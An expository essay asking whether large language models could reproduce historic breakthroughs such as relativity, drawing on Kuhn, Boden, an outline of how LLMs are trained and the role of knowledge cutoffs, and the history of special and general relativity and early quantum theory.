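# Creative and disruptive insights in human history and what large language models can produce

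## What counts as a disruptive insight, and how language models produce text

A creative and disruptive insight (CDI) is an idea whose concepts were not appreciably present in human knowledge before it and which changed human affairs after it. Calculus, special relativity and quantum mechanics are the usual examples. Most new work, including most good work, instead extends concepts that people already use or joins them in a new way. The term CDI comes from *The Einstein Test* (2025), in which Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld proposed that reproducing a historic CDI would be a sign that a machine was on its way to exceeding human intelligence.

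The question now mostly concerns large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from existing text. Whether they can produce a concept missing from that text depends partly on how they work and partly on what counts as a new concept. Historians and philosophers had been arguing about new concepts for decades before language models existed.

### Kuhn on normal science and revolutions

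Much of that argument goes back to Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist who turned to the history of science. His book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) divides the development of a science into long settled periods and occasional upheavals. In a settled period, which Kuhn called normal science, the researchers in a field share theories, instruments, standards and model solutions to problems. Together these make up their paradigm. Their daily work is puzzle-solving, in which they expect, as with a crossword, that an answer exists and that familiar methods will find it. Astronomers in the tradition of Ptolemy, who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe, could spend whole careers improving their predictions of where the planets would appear without asking whether the Earth moved.

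An anomaly is an observation that the accepted theory fails to explain, and Kuhn thought that scientists mostly ignore anomalies or explain them away. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a single reproducible anomaly should be enough to reject a theory. Kuhn answered that every theory always faces anomalies, and that researchers lose confidence only when especially troublesome ones accumulate or when one disrupts ordinary practice, for instance by casting doubt on an instrument that the whole field uses. He called this loss of confidence a crisis. Rival schemes then compete, and if one wins over the field, the paradigm changes in a scientific revolution and a new period of normal science begins.

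In Kuhn's account, a revolution usually needs few new observations. Researchers instead reorganise familiar material under different concepts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) describes, and relativity is the standard example. If that is right, the written record may already contain the raw material for a machine to make a breakthrough. But old words change their meaning in a revolution. Newton's mass stays constant, whereas Einstein's can turn into energy, and Kuhn concluded that nobody can fully translate one theory into the language of the other. On his view, text written before a revolution lacks even the vocabulary for what comes next. His critics see a narrower gap, because two words can differ in sense and still refer to the same quantity, so one can compare the theories and call Einstein's more accurate.

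Kuhn described the conditions under which scientists look for new concepts, but he admitted that he had no idea how they come up with the one that succeeds during a crisis.

Critics first attacked the word "paradigm". Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic reader, counted at least twenty-two uses of it in the book. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn attributed most of this variety to loose style but conceded that two different meanings remained. One was the whole set of commitments that a scientific community shares, which he proposed calling a "disciplinary matrix". The other, narrower meaning was the worked examples, such as the inclined plane and the pendulum, from which students learn to see a new problem as similar to one they have already solved.

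The other common complaint is that real revolutions are rarely clean breaks. Stephen Toulmin argued in 1970 that revisions of basic ideas happen far more often than Kuhn supposed, with less drama, and in the middle of normal science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* gives the example of DNA's double helix, which transformed biology without a preceding crisis and without overturning a paradigm. Historians of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries have likewise found that the supposed revolutionaries, including Copernicus and Newton, still worked partly within older traditions. Kuhn also conceded in his postscript that a revolution can be small, affecting perhaps fewer than twenty-five specialists, and that a crisis usually, but not always, comes first. These concessions make the theory more plausible but less useful for classifying insights, because if revolutions come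 in all sizes, anyone who wants to label an insight "disruptive" has to pick a threshold.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Whereas Kuhn wrote about communities, the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden wrote about how a single mind or program arrives at an idea. Her *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate novel and valuable ideas and distinguishes three ways of doing so.

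Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Boden's example from science is William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump. People knew about hearts and pumps, and Harvey saw that they shared a structure. Much of what people call recombination is combinational creativity.

Exploratory creativity means finding out what is possible within the rules of an accepted style of thinking. Examples are a painter who produces a striking new canvas in an established style and a chemist who works out which molecules a theory of bonding allows.

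Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Boden's example is benzene. Chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene's string closes into a ring, and this led to the field now known as aromatic chemistry.

Boden does not rank the other two kinds as second-rate. In her view, the great majority of historically new work by professional scientists and artists is exploratory, and even Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring a space that a rare transformation had opened. She also concedes that no sharp line separates exploration from transformation. Any change of rule, however trivial, makes something newly possible, so somebody has to judge whether the change was superficial or deep. Geraint Wiggins, a computer scientist,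 goes further and describes transformation as itself a kind of exploration, a search through possible sets of rules. Boden replies that exploration leaves all the starting rules unchanged, while transformation alters some of them. If Wiggins is right, a program that searches well might reach a transformation by searching over rules, without a separate faculty for it.

Boden expected combination to be the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for a machine. A program could easily generate endless pairings, but telling the apt ones from the silly ones took general and cultural knowledge that no program had in 2009. Language models have since learned a great deal of this knowledge from text, which is probably one reason sceptics now focus on transformation.

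She also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A schoolchild who works out a known theorem unaided is creative only in the personal sense. The same would be true of a machine that arrived at relativity today without having been shown the answer, so the distinction matters for any test that uses old discoveries.

### The 2025 definition and its soft spots

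Benrimoh and colleagues borrow Kuhn's language of paradigm shifts, but they define a CDI by a thought experiment. Someone reads the entire written record of human knowledge as it stood before the insight, and then again as it stood after. The insight is a CDI if that reader could easily show both that the new concepts "were simply not present in an appreciable form" beforehand and that they led to significant changes in human affairs afterwards.

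They then exclude chance finds, such as penicillin, and the results of exhaustive search, such as the periodic table. They argue that luck and brute enumeration strain the meaning of intelligence, and that repeating an exhaustive search might take too much time or money. Both examples are debatable. The definition does admit insights that begin with a chance event that someone recognises as an opportunity, which arguably fits Alexander Fleming noticing in 1928 that bacteria had died around a stray mould. Mendeleev's periodic table left gaps for undiscovered elements, which looks more like a bold conjecture than a completed search.

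Benrimoh and colleagues allow a disruptive insight to be collective and gradual, so quantum mechanics qualifies even though many physicists built it over decades. But they also require that one can set a clear "before" and "after". This is difficult for a theory that developed over a quarter of a century, because the last date on which its concepts were still absent is a matter of judgement.

The vaguest words in the definition are "appreciable form", as Darwin's case shows. Kuhn pointed out that by 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, naturalists had been gathering evidence for evolution for decades, and Lamarck, Chambers and Spencer had already proposed theories of it. The idea that evolution has no goal was more nearly Darwin's own. He therefore fails the test if the concept is "species change over time", which was plainly present before him, but very likely passes if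 it is "species change through selection, toward nothing in particular". The definition gives no rule for how narrowly to define the concept, and a critic who looks hard enough can find a forerunner for almost any idea.

The second half of the comparison can only be made after a delay. Few people paid attention to Copernicus for half a century after he published, so anyone applying the definition in 1560 would have had to leave him out. The definition also excludes any recent result, by a human or a machine, whose consequences have not had time to appear. Benrimoh and colleagues restrict themselves to physics and mathematics, partly to keep the checking manageable, since an expert in those fields can establish that two differently worded ideas are formally equivalent.

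### How a language model is made

A language model works on tokens, which *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) describes as the smallest units of text that a model can process. A token is typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every token that could come next.

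The first stage, pre-training, sets the weights. Developers collect an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and filter it; Alampara and colleagues note that smaller collections of better text can beat larger ones. The training program then runs through this text, and at each position it compares the model's probabilities with the token that really follows. The penalty is

$$-\ln p(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

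Suppose the text reads "the apple fell from the tree". A model that gave "tree" a probability of 0.5 gets a penalty of about 0.7, and one that gave it 0.01 gets about 4.6. The program adjusts every weight slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody enters facts or grammar by hand. Training favours weights that capture grammar, facts and common patterns of reasoning because those weights predict text better.

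After pre-training, a language model continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may well respond with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on examples of requests paired with good responses, in a second stage called instruction tuning.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Sometimes the score reflects which answers people preferred. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment, improvements in capability increasingly come from work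 done after the initial training. Models do produce text by predicting the next word, but that description leaves out how training shapes the predictions, and reinforcement learning can strengthen approaches that no human ever wrote down. It works best where a reliable check exists, as with a proof that a computer can verify. There is no comparable automatic check for whether a new concept of time is worth adopting.

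To generate text, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. Recent models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, where they can try an approach, find an error and start over. Developers also connect them to tools such as web search, a programming environment or a proof checker. A model that uses such tools over many steps to reach a goal is called an agent. The model's weights normally stay fixed during use, so whatever it works out in one session is lost unless someone saves it in a file or includes it in later training.

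### Knowledge cutoffs, and why reciting relativity proves nothing

Pre-training uses a fixed collection of text, so every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date when that text ends. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) gives December 2023 for Meta's Llama 3.1 and September 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-5, and says that the Chinese model Qwen3 has no publicly documented cutoff. A search tool lets a model fetch later information but doesn't change its cutoff.

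All these cutoffs fall more than a century after Einstein published special relativity in 1905. The training text of any current model contains the theory in textbooks, lecture notes, encyclopedias and popular books, with derivations at every level of difficulty. When such a model explains why moving clocks run slow, it is reproducing an explanation that appeared many times in its training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) defines a discovery as a statement absent from the training data, but notes that absence alone is not enough. The sum of two long numbers may also be absent, yet it follows trivially from the data. For a discovery, the data make the statement more plausible than noise but don't settle whether it is true.

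Memorisation in this sense does not require word-for-word copying, and it is greater for famous texts. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark built from historical books, avoided well-known works, and in a test of whether models had memorised its texts, they scored zero in 240 tries. The risk is highest for books that people often quote on the web, and a historic breakthrough in physics is close to the worst case.

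Asking a model to forget doesn't help much either. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) studies prompts that tell a modern model its memory ends on 31 December of a chosen year and that it must assume it learned nothing later. Such a prompt can change what the model writes but not its weights, which already favour the path that history took. We would not credit a physicist who pretended not to know relativity with discovering it, and a model prompted this way is in much the same position.

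A more thorough test removes the knowledge by further training. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, did this for well-known computer science algorithms and then asked the models to work them out again. The models failed on nearly half, and the ones they recovered tended to be simple in structure or in their core idea. Without any removal, blocking the model from writing the algorithm's name lowered the recovery rate by 19 to 39%, which suggests that much of the apparent reasoning relies on recall. The failure rate is hard to interpret precisely. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may leave traces of the target algorithm behind, which would make the models look more capable, while any damage to neighbouring knowledge would make them look less capable.

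The cleaner remedy is to train a model from scratch on only old text, producing a vintage language model. Even then, later knowledge can slip in, a problem known as temporal leakage. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for it with questions about 2,344 dated events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff reveals a leak, but one about an earlier event is ambiguous, because the model may have learned of it from a modern account misfiled among the old documents. Leaked concepts are harder to detect than leaked events, since an editor's modern preface to a nineteenth-century physics text can contain a later idea without mentioning any date.

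## What the history of relativity and quantum theory shows

Earlier writing already contained nearly all the equations and several of the ideas of special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space, time and motion. It contained much less of general relativity, his 1915 theory of gravity, so a machine working from earlier text would have to add more to reach general relativity.

### The ether and the missing shift

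In the 1860s and early 1870s the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell joined electricity, magnetism and light in a single theory. His equations imply waves that travel through empty space at

$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mu_0 \varepsilon_0}}$$

where the two constants set the strength of magnetic and electric effects. Laboratory measurements of the constants gave a speed very close to that of light, so Maxwell concluded that light is a wave of this kind. Every other known wave travelled in some material. He and nearly all his contemporaries therefore assumed that a medium, the ether, filled space, and they took *c* to be the speed of light relative to it. The Earth moves round the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so an ether wind ought to blow through every laboratory.

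Physicists disagreed about this wind. Augustin Fresnel thought that the ether stays still, except that transparent materials drag it along slightly. George Stokes thought that the Earth carries the nearby ether with it. In 1850 Hippolyte Fizeau sent light through flowing water and found that the water carried the light along at only part of the water's speed, as Fresnel's theory predicted. The American physicist Albert Michelson designed an experiment to decide between the two theories. After other physicists found an error in his first calculation, he repeated the experiment in 1887 with the chemist Edward Morley.

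They split a beam of light, sent the halves along two perpendicular arms and let them recombine into a pattern of bright and dark fringes. A wind of speed *v* should delay the light travelling along it slightly more than the light travelling across it. Turning the apparatus through a right angle swaps the arms, so the pattern should move by

$$\frac{2D}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{v^2}{c^2}$$

fringes, where *D* is the length of the light path in each arm and *λ* the wavelength. Repeated reflections made *D* about eleven metres, or twenty million wavelengths of yellow light. Since $v^2/c^2$ is $10^{-8}$, the expected shift was 0.4 of a fringe. They floated the apparatus on mercury and took readings at sixteen positions as it turned. Michelson and Morley, in *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether*, reported that the actual shift was certainly less than a twentieth of the expected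 one and probably less than a fortieth.

Michelson and Morley concluded from their 1887 experiment only that any ether wind at the Earth's surface was weak and that Fresnel's explanation of aberration had failed, though textbooks often say the experiment abolished the ether. A year earlier, they had repeated Fizeau's experiment more precisely and confirmed Fresnel's prediction. Physicists now had experimental evidence both for and against a stationary ether.

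### Lorentz and Poincaré repair the theory

The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz kept the idea of a stationary ether and proposed in 1892, as George FitzGerald had before him, that objects shrink along their direction of motion by the factor $\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$. This contraction would be just enough to cancel the shift expected in Michelson's experiment. At the Earth's orbital speed, it would shorten the planet's diameter by about six centimetres. Lorentz argued that the forces between molecules might change with motion as electrical forces do, so that a moving rod would settle at a shorter length, but he had little independent evidence for this. In *Electromagnetic Phenomena in a System Moving with any Velocity* (1904), he wrote that Michelson's negative result had led him and FitzGerald to conclude that moving objects contract.

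Lorentz also needed to show why other optical experiments failed to reveal the Earth's motion. He found that Maxwell's equations keep almost the same form in a moving laboratory if one replaces the time *t* with

$$t' = t - \frac{vx}{c^2}$$

which depends on the position *x*. He called this quantity "local time". According to Darrigol (2005), in *The Genesis of the Theory of Relativity*, a history of the episode from the 1720s on, Lorentz regarded it as an aid to solving difficult equations and assigned it no direct physical meaning. The real time was the one kept by clocks at rest in the ether.

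The French mathematician Henri Poincaré did give local time a meaning. In 1898 he pointed out that nobody directly perceives whether two distant events happen at the same moment, so physicists have to adopt a rule for deciding. In 1900 he applied this to Lorentz's theory. He considered two travelling observers who set their watches by exchanging light signals. If they are unaware of their motion and assume that the signals take equally long in both directions, their watches will show local time, to a first approximation.

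Poincaré went further over the next few years. In a lecture at St Louis in September 1904, he listed the principle of relativity, that the laws of physics are the same for an observer at rest and for one in uniform motion, among the basic principles of physics. He also speculated about a new mechanics in which nothing exceeds the speed of light. In June 1905 he published the exact form of Lorentz's equations, and soon afterwards a long memoir that treated them as rotations in a four-dimensional space. But he believed in the ether all his life. He thought that clocks at rest in it show the true time and moving clocks only an apparent time, even though no experiment could distinguish the two.

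### Einstein's two postulates

Einstein's paper of June 1905, written while he was a patent examiner in Bern, begins with a magnet and a coil of wire. If the magnet moves towards the coil, a current flows, and the accepted theory attributed it to an electric field around the magnet. If the coil moves towards the magnet, the same current flows, but the theory attributed it to a different force on the charges, with no electric field. Several physicists had noticed this, and most were untroubled by it. Einstein thought something was wrong with a theory that treated the two cases differently when no one could observe a difference between them.

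Einstein tried other ideas before he arrived at a new concept of time. As late as 1901 he was planning an experiment to detect motion through the ether. After he gave up the ether, he first tried letting the speed of light depend on the speed of its source, as the speed of a bullet depends on the speed of the gun. This would have satisfied the principle of relativity and kept the old concept of time, but it led to absurd results for accelerating sources. By his later account, he saw the solution in the spring of 1905 during a conversation with his friend Michele Besso.

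Einstein (1905), in *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, postulates that the laws of physics are the same in all uniformly moving systems and that light in empty space always travels at *c*, whatever the motion of its source. These postulates seem to contradict each other, since someone chasing a light beam ought to find it slower. Einstein traced the contradiction to an assumption about time. He defined two distant clocks as synchronised if light takes as long to go from the first to the second as it takes to return. It follows that clocks synchronised for one observer are not synchronised for another moving past them. He also remarked that existing theory "tacitly assumes" that a moving rod has the same length for someone travelling with it and someone watching it pass. Without these assumptions, the postulates are compatible, and he derived Lorentz's equations from them without using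 Maxwell's theory.

Earlier in 1905, Einstein had argued that light sometimes behaves like a stream of particles, which Maxwell's equations don't allow. *On the Special Theory of Relativity and Electromagnetism* (de Lange and Raab, 2026) quotes his 1952 remark that he already knew in 1905 that Maxwell's theory could not be valid in general. He therefore kept only the constant speed of light from Maxwell's theory.

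### The same equations with two meanings of time

The equations that Lorentz, Poincaré and Einstein shared, now called the Lorentz transformation, relate the position *x* and time *t* of an event in one system to its position *x′* and time *t′* in another that moves past at speed *v*:

$$x' = \gamma (x - vt), \qquad t' = \gamma\left(t - \frac{vx}{c^2}\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

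Suppose a ship passes the Earth at 0.6*c*, and both set their clocks to zero at that moment. Then $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{1-0.36} = 1.25$. We measure time in seconds and distance in light-seconds, the distance light travels in a second, so that *c* equals 1.

After 5 seconds on Earth, the ship is 3 light-seconds away. In the ship's coordinates, its position at that moment is $x' = 1.25 \times (3-3) = 0$, because it is at its own origin, and the time is $t' = 1.25 \times (5 - 0.6\times 3) = 4$. A flash of light sent out as the ship passed Earth has travelled 5 light-seconds from Earth. In the ship's coordinates, the flash is at $x' = 1.25\times(5-3) = 2.5$ and the time is $t' = 1.25\times(5-3) = 2.5$, so it has travelled 2.5 light-seconds in 2.5 seconds, which is the same speed as in Earth's coordinates.

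Lorentz, Poincaré and Einstein would all have agreed on this arithmetic. If the Earth is at rest in the ether, then for Lorentz in 1904 the real time when the ship is 3 light-seconds away is 5 seconds, and the 4 seconds is an auxiliary number. Poincaré would have called the 4 seconds the ship's apparent time. In Einstein's theory, 4 seconds is the time on the ship in the same sense that 5 seconds is the time on Earth.

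The difference is clearer from the ship's side. When the ship's clock reads 5, the Earth is 3 light-seconds behind it, and the inverse transformation gives $1.25\times(5-0.6\times 3) = 4$ for the Earth's clock. So each side finds that the other's clock runs slow. In the ether theory, the Earth's finding is true and the ship's is an illusion caused by badly synchronised clocks. In Einstein's theory both are true, because the two sides disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. If two lamps 5 light-seconds apart, one beside the ship and the other ahead of it, both flash at time zero as measured from Earth, the ship's crew finds that the far lamp flashed 3.75 seconds before the near one.

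No measurement could decide between these two accounts, since they predict the same readings on every instrument. In 1906 the German physicist Walter Kaufmann published measurements on fast electrons that seemed to contradict both. In *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution*, the philosopher and historian Michel Janssen describes the two theories as competing interpretations of the same symmetry and prefers Einstein's because it explains more. Lorentz has to assume that the forces which hold matter together happen to obey the same symmetry as electricity and light. In Einstein's theory they all obey it because it is a symmetry of space and time. Harvey Brown, a philosopher of physics, disagrees and holds that rods and clocks behave as they do because of the forces inside them. Janssen rejects that view in *Drawing the line between kinematics and dynamics in special relativity*.

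Einstein thus took over many existing ideas. According to Darrigol, Poincaré and Alfred Bucherer already had the principle of relativity, Emil Cohn and Bucherer had rejected the ether, and Cohn, Poincaré and Max Abraham had given local time a physical interpretation. Joseph Larmor and Cohn had hinted that moving clocks run slow. If special relativity could be explained as a recombination of existing ideas, these would be the ideas. But none of these physicists had changed the concepts of space and time themselves or derived the equations from two postulates. Einstein described the step modestly in 1907, writing that it had been enough to realise that Lorentz's local time could simply be defined as time.

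Special relativity is therefore an awkward case for Benrimoh and colleagues' definition of a CDI. The equations and the suggestion that simultaneity is a matter of convention both existed before June 1905. The idea that no observer's time is the true one had appeared only in Cohn's work, if at all, and the theory counts as disruptive only if that idea is the concept in question.

### Gravity, and how little the data demanded

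Special relativity conflicted with Newton's theory of gravity, because Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance and in special relativity nothing can travel faster than light. By 1905 Poincaré had sketched a modest fix, which adjusted Newton's law so that gravity travels at the speed of light. Einstein worked on a different question, which most physicists didn't consider a problem.

The mass of a body appears in two places in Newton's physics. Inertial mass determines how hard it is to accelerate the body, and gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. A falling body therefore accelerates at

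$$a = \frac{m_{\text{grav}}}{m_{\text{inert}}}\, g$$

and since all bodies fall alike, the two masses must be equal. Newton had tested this with pendulums, and by 1890 the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös had confirmed it to about one part in twenty million. Nothing in Newton's theory explains why it should be so. Einstein recalled that he had not known of Eötvös's measurements when he began and had hardly doubted the equality anyway.

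In 1907 Einstein realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. From this he developed the equivalence principle, which he later illustrated with a lift. If a rope pulled a closed lift upward, far from any planet, so that it sped up by 9.8 metres per second every second, a person inside would feel their normal weight and see dropped objects hit the floor together. No experiment inside a small lift can distinguish this from standing still on the Earth. If the two situations are equivalent, inertial mass and gravitational mass have to be equal.

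The principle also yields predictions from simple reasoning. Suppose a lamp on the floor of the accelerating lift sends light up to the ceiling, a height *h* above. The light takes about *h/c* seconds to arrive, and by then the ceiling has gained a speed of *gh/c* away from where the light started, so the light arrives with its frequency lowered by the fraction $gh/c^2$. The principle implies that the same must happen on Earth, so a clock on the floor runs slower than one at the ceiling. For a tower 22.5 metres high, the fraction is about $2.5\times10^{-15}$. Robert Pound and Glen Rebka measured this shift in 1960, more than fifty years after Einstein predicted it. A beam of light crossing the lift must also appear to bend towards the floor, so gravity must bend light.

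Almost no data in 1907 made any of this necessary. The only well-known failure of Newton's theory in the solar system concerned Mercury. The point where its orbit comes nearest the Sun slowly moves forward, and the pull of the other planets explained all but about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) of this motion per century. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had identified the excess in 1859, and astronomers had less drastic explanations, such as an undiscovered planet or a cloud of dust near the Sun. Einstein hoped from 1907 that a new theory would explain the excess, but he used it to check his ideas rather than as their starting point.

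The theory then took eight years. By 1912 Einstein had concluded that gravity must be a matter of the geometry of space and time, and his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, showed him that the tools for curved geometry already existed in the work of Bernhard Riemann and later mathematicians. They published a first version in 1913. Einstein and Besso worked out what it implied for Mercury and got 18 arcseconds, less than half the required value, but Einstein kept the theory for two more years. In November 1915 he arrived at the final equations, from which Mercury's orbit should turn in each revolution by

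$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a (1-e^2)}$$

where *M* is the mass of the Sun, *a* the average radius of the orbit in the sense of half its long axis, and *e* a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this gives $5.0\times 10^{-7}$ radians per revolution, and 415 revolutions a century add up to 43 arcseconds.

The mathematics was therefore in print, and the idea that physical space could be curved was not new either. De Lange and Raab note that the English mathematician William Clifford proposed in 1876 that matter and its motion go together with changes in the curvature of space. But he had no equations for this, and he considered only space, not time. As far as anyone knows, nobody before Einstein connected curvature with the fact that all bodies fall alike, which had been common knowledge since Galileo.

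### Planck's calculating device

Experimental data influenced the origin of quantum theory much more than that of relativity. By 1900, physicists in Berlin had precisely measured how much energy hot objects radiate at each frequency. New results that autumn showed that the accepted formula failed at low frequencies. Max Planck found a formula that fitted all the measurements and then looked for a way to derive it.

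He imagined the walls of a hot cavity as a collection of oscillators that absorb and emit radiation, and he borrowed a method from Ludwig Boltzmann for counting the ways in which they can share out energy. The method involves cutting the energy into small portions. Boltzmann had used such portions for convenience in counting and let their size shrink to zero at the end. Planck got his formula only if the portions kept a definite size, $h\nu$, proportional to the frequency $\nu$. The average energy of an oscillator at temperature *T* is then

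$$\bar{E} = \frac{h\nu}{e^{h\nu/kT}-1}$$

where *k* is a constant that converts temperature into energy. Older physics gave *kT* at every frequency. When $h\nu$ is a hundredth of *kT*, Planck's expression gives 0.995 *kT*, which is nearly the same. When $h\nu$ is ten times *kT*, it gives less than a two-thousandth of *kT*, because a single portion now costs far more energy than the oscillator typically has.

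Planck later called the step a purely formal assumption. Historians still disagree about what he believed in 1900. Kuhn argued in a 1978 book that Planck did not yet think the oscillators could really have only certain energies, and that physicists have read the later theory back into his papers.

Einstein made the portions into a claim about light in March 1905. He worked out how the entropy of high-frequency radiation, a measure of its disorder, changes when its volume goes from $V_0$ to $V$, and he put the result next to the known formula for a gas of *N* independent molecules. In modern notation:

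$$\Delta S_{\text{light}} = k\,\frac{E}{h\nu}\,\ln\frac{V}{V_0}, \qquad \Delta S_{\text{gas}} = k\,N\,\ln\frac{V}{V_0}$$

The two match if radiation with total energy *E* consists of $E/h\nu$ separate particles. He proposed that it does, at least in its dealings with matter, and applied the idea to the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If one particle of light gives all its energy to one electron, and the electron needs an energy *W* to escape, then the fastest electrons leave with energy

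$$E_{\max} = h\nu - W$$

For potassium, *W* is about 2.3 electronvolts. A particle of red light carries about 1.8 electronvolts, so red light releases no electrons however bright it is. A particle of violet light carries about 3.1 and releases electrons with energies of up to 0.8. The German physicist Philipp Lenard had found in 1902 that brighter light does not make the electrons faster, but nobody had yet measured how their energy depends on the light's frequency.

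Few physicists at first believed Einstein's idea that light consists of quanta. In 1913 Planck and three colleagues recommended him for the Prussian Academy of Sciences and asked its members to forgive him for going too far with light quanta. Robert Millikan confirmed Einstein's photoelectric equation in careful experiments published in 1916 and still called the hypothesis behind it reckless. Most physicists accepted particles of light only in the 1920s. Experiments can thus confirm a formula well before people agree on what it means.

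### A leap, or ideas in the air?

Historians have long argued over how much of relativity and quantum theory to credit to individuals. Darrigol finds that special relativity came from a long process with at least three main contributors, though he still credits Einstein with the most radical break. He rejects three popular stories: that the theory came in a stroke of genius nobody can explain, that the ether experiments forced it on physicists, and that Einstein reached it through philosophy with little interest in the physics of his day.

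The historian Jürgen Renn puts more weight on what Einstein inherited. Weinstein (2025), in *Einstein, Evolution of Knowledge, and the Anthropocene*, sets out and criticises his account, in which new theories grow where two bodies of knowledge give incompatible answers to the same question. Special relativity arose between mechanics and electromagnetism, and general relativity between special relativity and Newton's gravity. On Renn's account, Einstein reorganised existing tools, including local time and Riemann's geometry, and a whole community then took decades to finish the work. Weinstein objects that having a tool is different from knowing what to do with it. Poincaré had the principle of relativity, the exact equations and the interpretation of local time in terms of light signals, but he still kept the ether. She also objects that Renn treats Lorentz as an originator and Einstein as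 a reorganiser, although Lorentz had inherited materials too.

Giacomini (2025), in *Lorentz, Poincaré, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity*, places the revolution forty years earlier, in Maxwell's theory, which replaced instantaneous forces with fields and included a universal speed in the laws of physics. On this view, relativity was a necessary consequence of Maxwell's theory. This seems too strong, because Maxwell and most of his followers worked with the theory for decades without seeing any such consequence, and Lorentz's repair was consistent.

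There is some evidence that the ideas behind special relativity were already circulating before Einstein's 1905 paper. Giacomini (2026), in *Henri Poincaré's Saint Louis Lecture of 1904*, shows that the lecture was in print in several places before Einstein submitted his paper, and that mathematicians in Göttingen discussed it in January 1905. He adds that the lecture's availability does not prove that it influenced Einstein. Einstein had, however, read an earlier book by Poincaré that denied absolute time, and he wrote in 1955 that special relativity had been ripe for discovery in 1905.

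The most general argument on this side is multiple discovery. When several people reach the same result independently, it is hard to believe that the discovery depended on one exceptional mind. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus in the seventeenth century. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and both credited the economist Thomas Malthus, who had written about populations outgrowing their food. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases.

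But discoveries that share a name can differ more than the name suggests. In calculus, Newton thought of quantities flowing in time, while Leibniz thought of infinitely small differences. It is also often uncertain whether the discoveries were independent. Einstein's first papers on the statistical theory of heat, for example, closely parallel a 1902 book by the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs, which Einstein said he had not known. Giacomini (2026), in *Gibbs and Einstein in 1902*, found that a copy reached the university library in Basel on 10 April 1902, eleven weeks before Einstein's first paper on the subject arrived at the journal. This doesn't show that he read it, but historians can no longer assume that he had no access to it.

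General relativity fits the pattern least well. The mathematician David Hilbert came close to the final equations in November 1915, but he had heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory that summer. Several people could finish the work once the problem was clear, but there is no sign that anyone else was about to start from the equality of inertial and gravitational mass.

### Could someone have reasoned it out in 1750?

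The British physicist Frederick Lindemann used to say that scientists with their wits about them could have reached relativity by pure logic soon after Newton. De Lange and Raab tried to work out how. They start from the ordinary rule for changing between moving systems, $x' = x - vt$, and its reverse, $x = x' + vt'$. Together these imply that $t' = t$. The rule also implies that lengths are the same for everyone, and de Lange and Raab drop that. This allows an unknown factor γ, the same in both directions because neither system is special:

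$$x' = \gamma(x - vt), \qquad x = \gamma(x' + vt')$$

Solving the pair for *t′* gives

$$t' = \gamma\left(t - \frac{vx}{V^2}\right)$$

and a further argument shows that *V* must be the same for all moving systems. The algebra does not fix the value of *V*. If it is infinite, the result is ordinary physics with a single universal time. If it is finite, with $V^2$ positive, the result is relativity, and *V* is a speed limit. Fizeau's experiment with flowing water supplies the number. It showed water carrying light along at about 44% of the water's own speed, which is what the new rule for adding speeds predicts if *V* is the speed of light.

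The principle of relativity and some algebra are nearly enough to derive the equations, and both were available in the eighteenth century. Giovanni Saccheri had even tried the method of changing an assumption to see what follows, on Euclid's geometry in 1733. Yet there is no sign that anyone asked what happens if lengths are not the same for everyone. The first person to derive the equations in roughly this way was Vladimir Ignatowski in 1910, and he already knew the answer. De Lange and Raab consider Lindemann vindicated. Their reconstruction does show that the derivation is short, but that doesn't make the discovery easy, because people had no reason to doubt an assumption that nobody had ever seen fail.

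### What recurs, and how far to trust it

In each of these cases, physicists gave up an assumption they had not thought of as one. Before 1905 no textbook listed "all observers agree on which events are simultaneous" among the principles of mechanics, because it seemed to be part of what the word "time" meant. The same was true of the assumption that an oscillator can have any amount of energy. Such assumptions are difficult to look for in a body of text because the text rarely states them.

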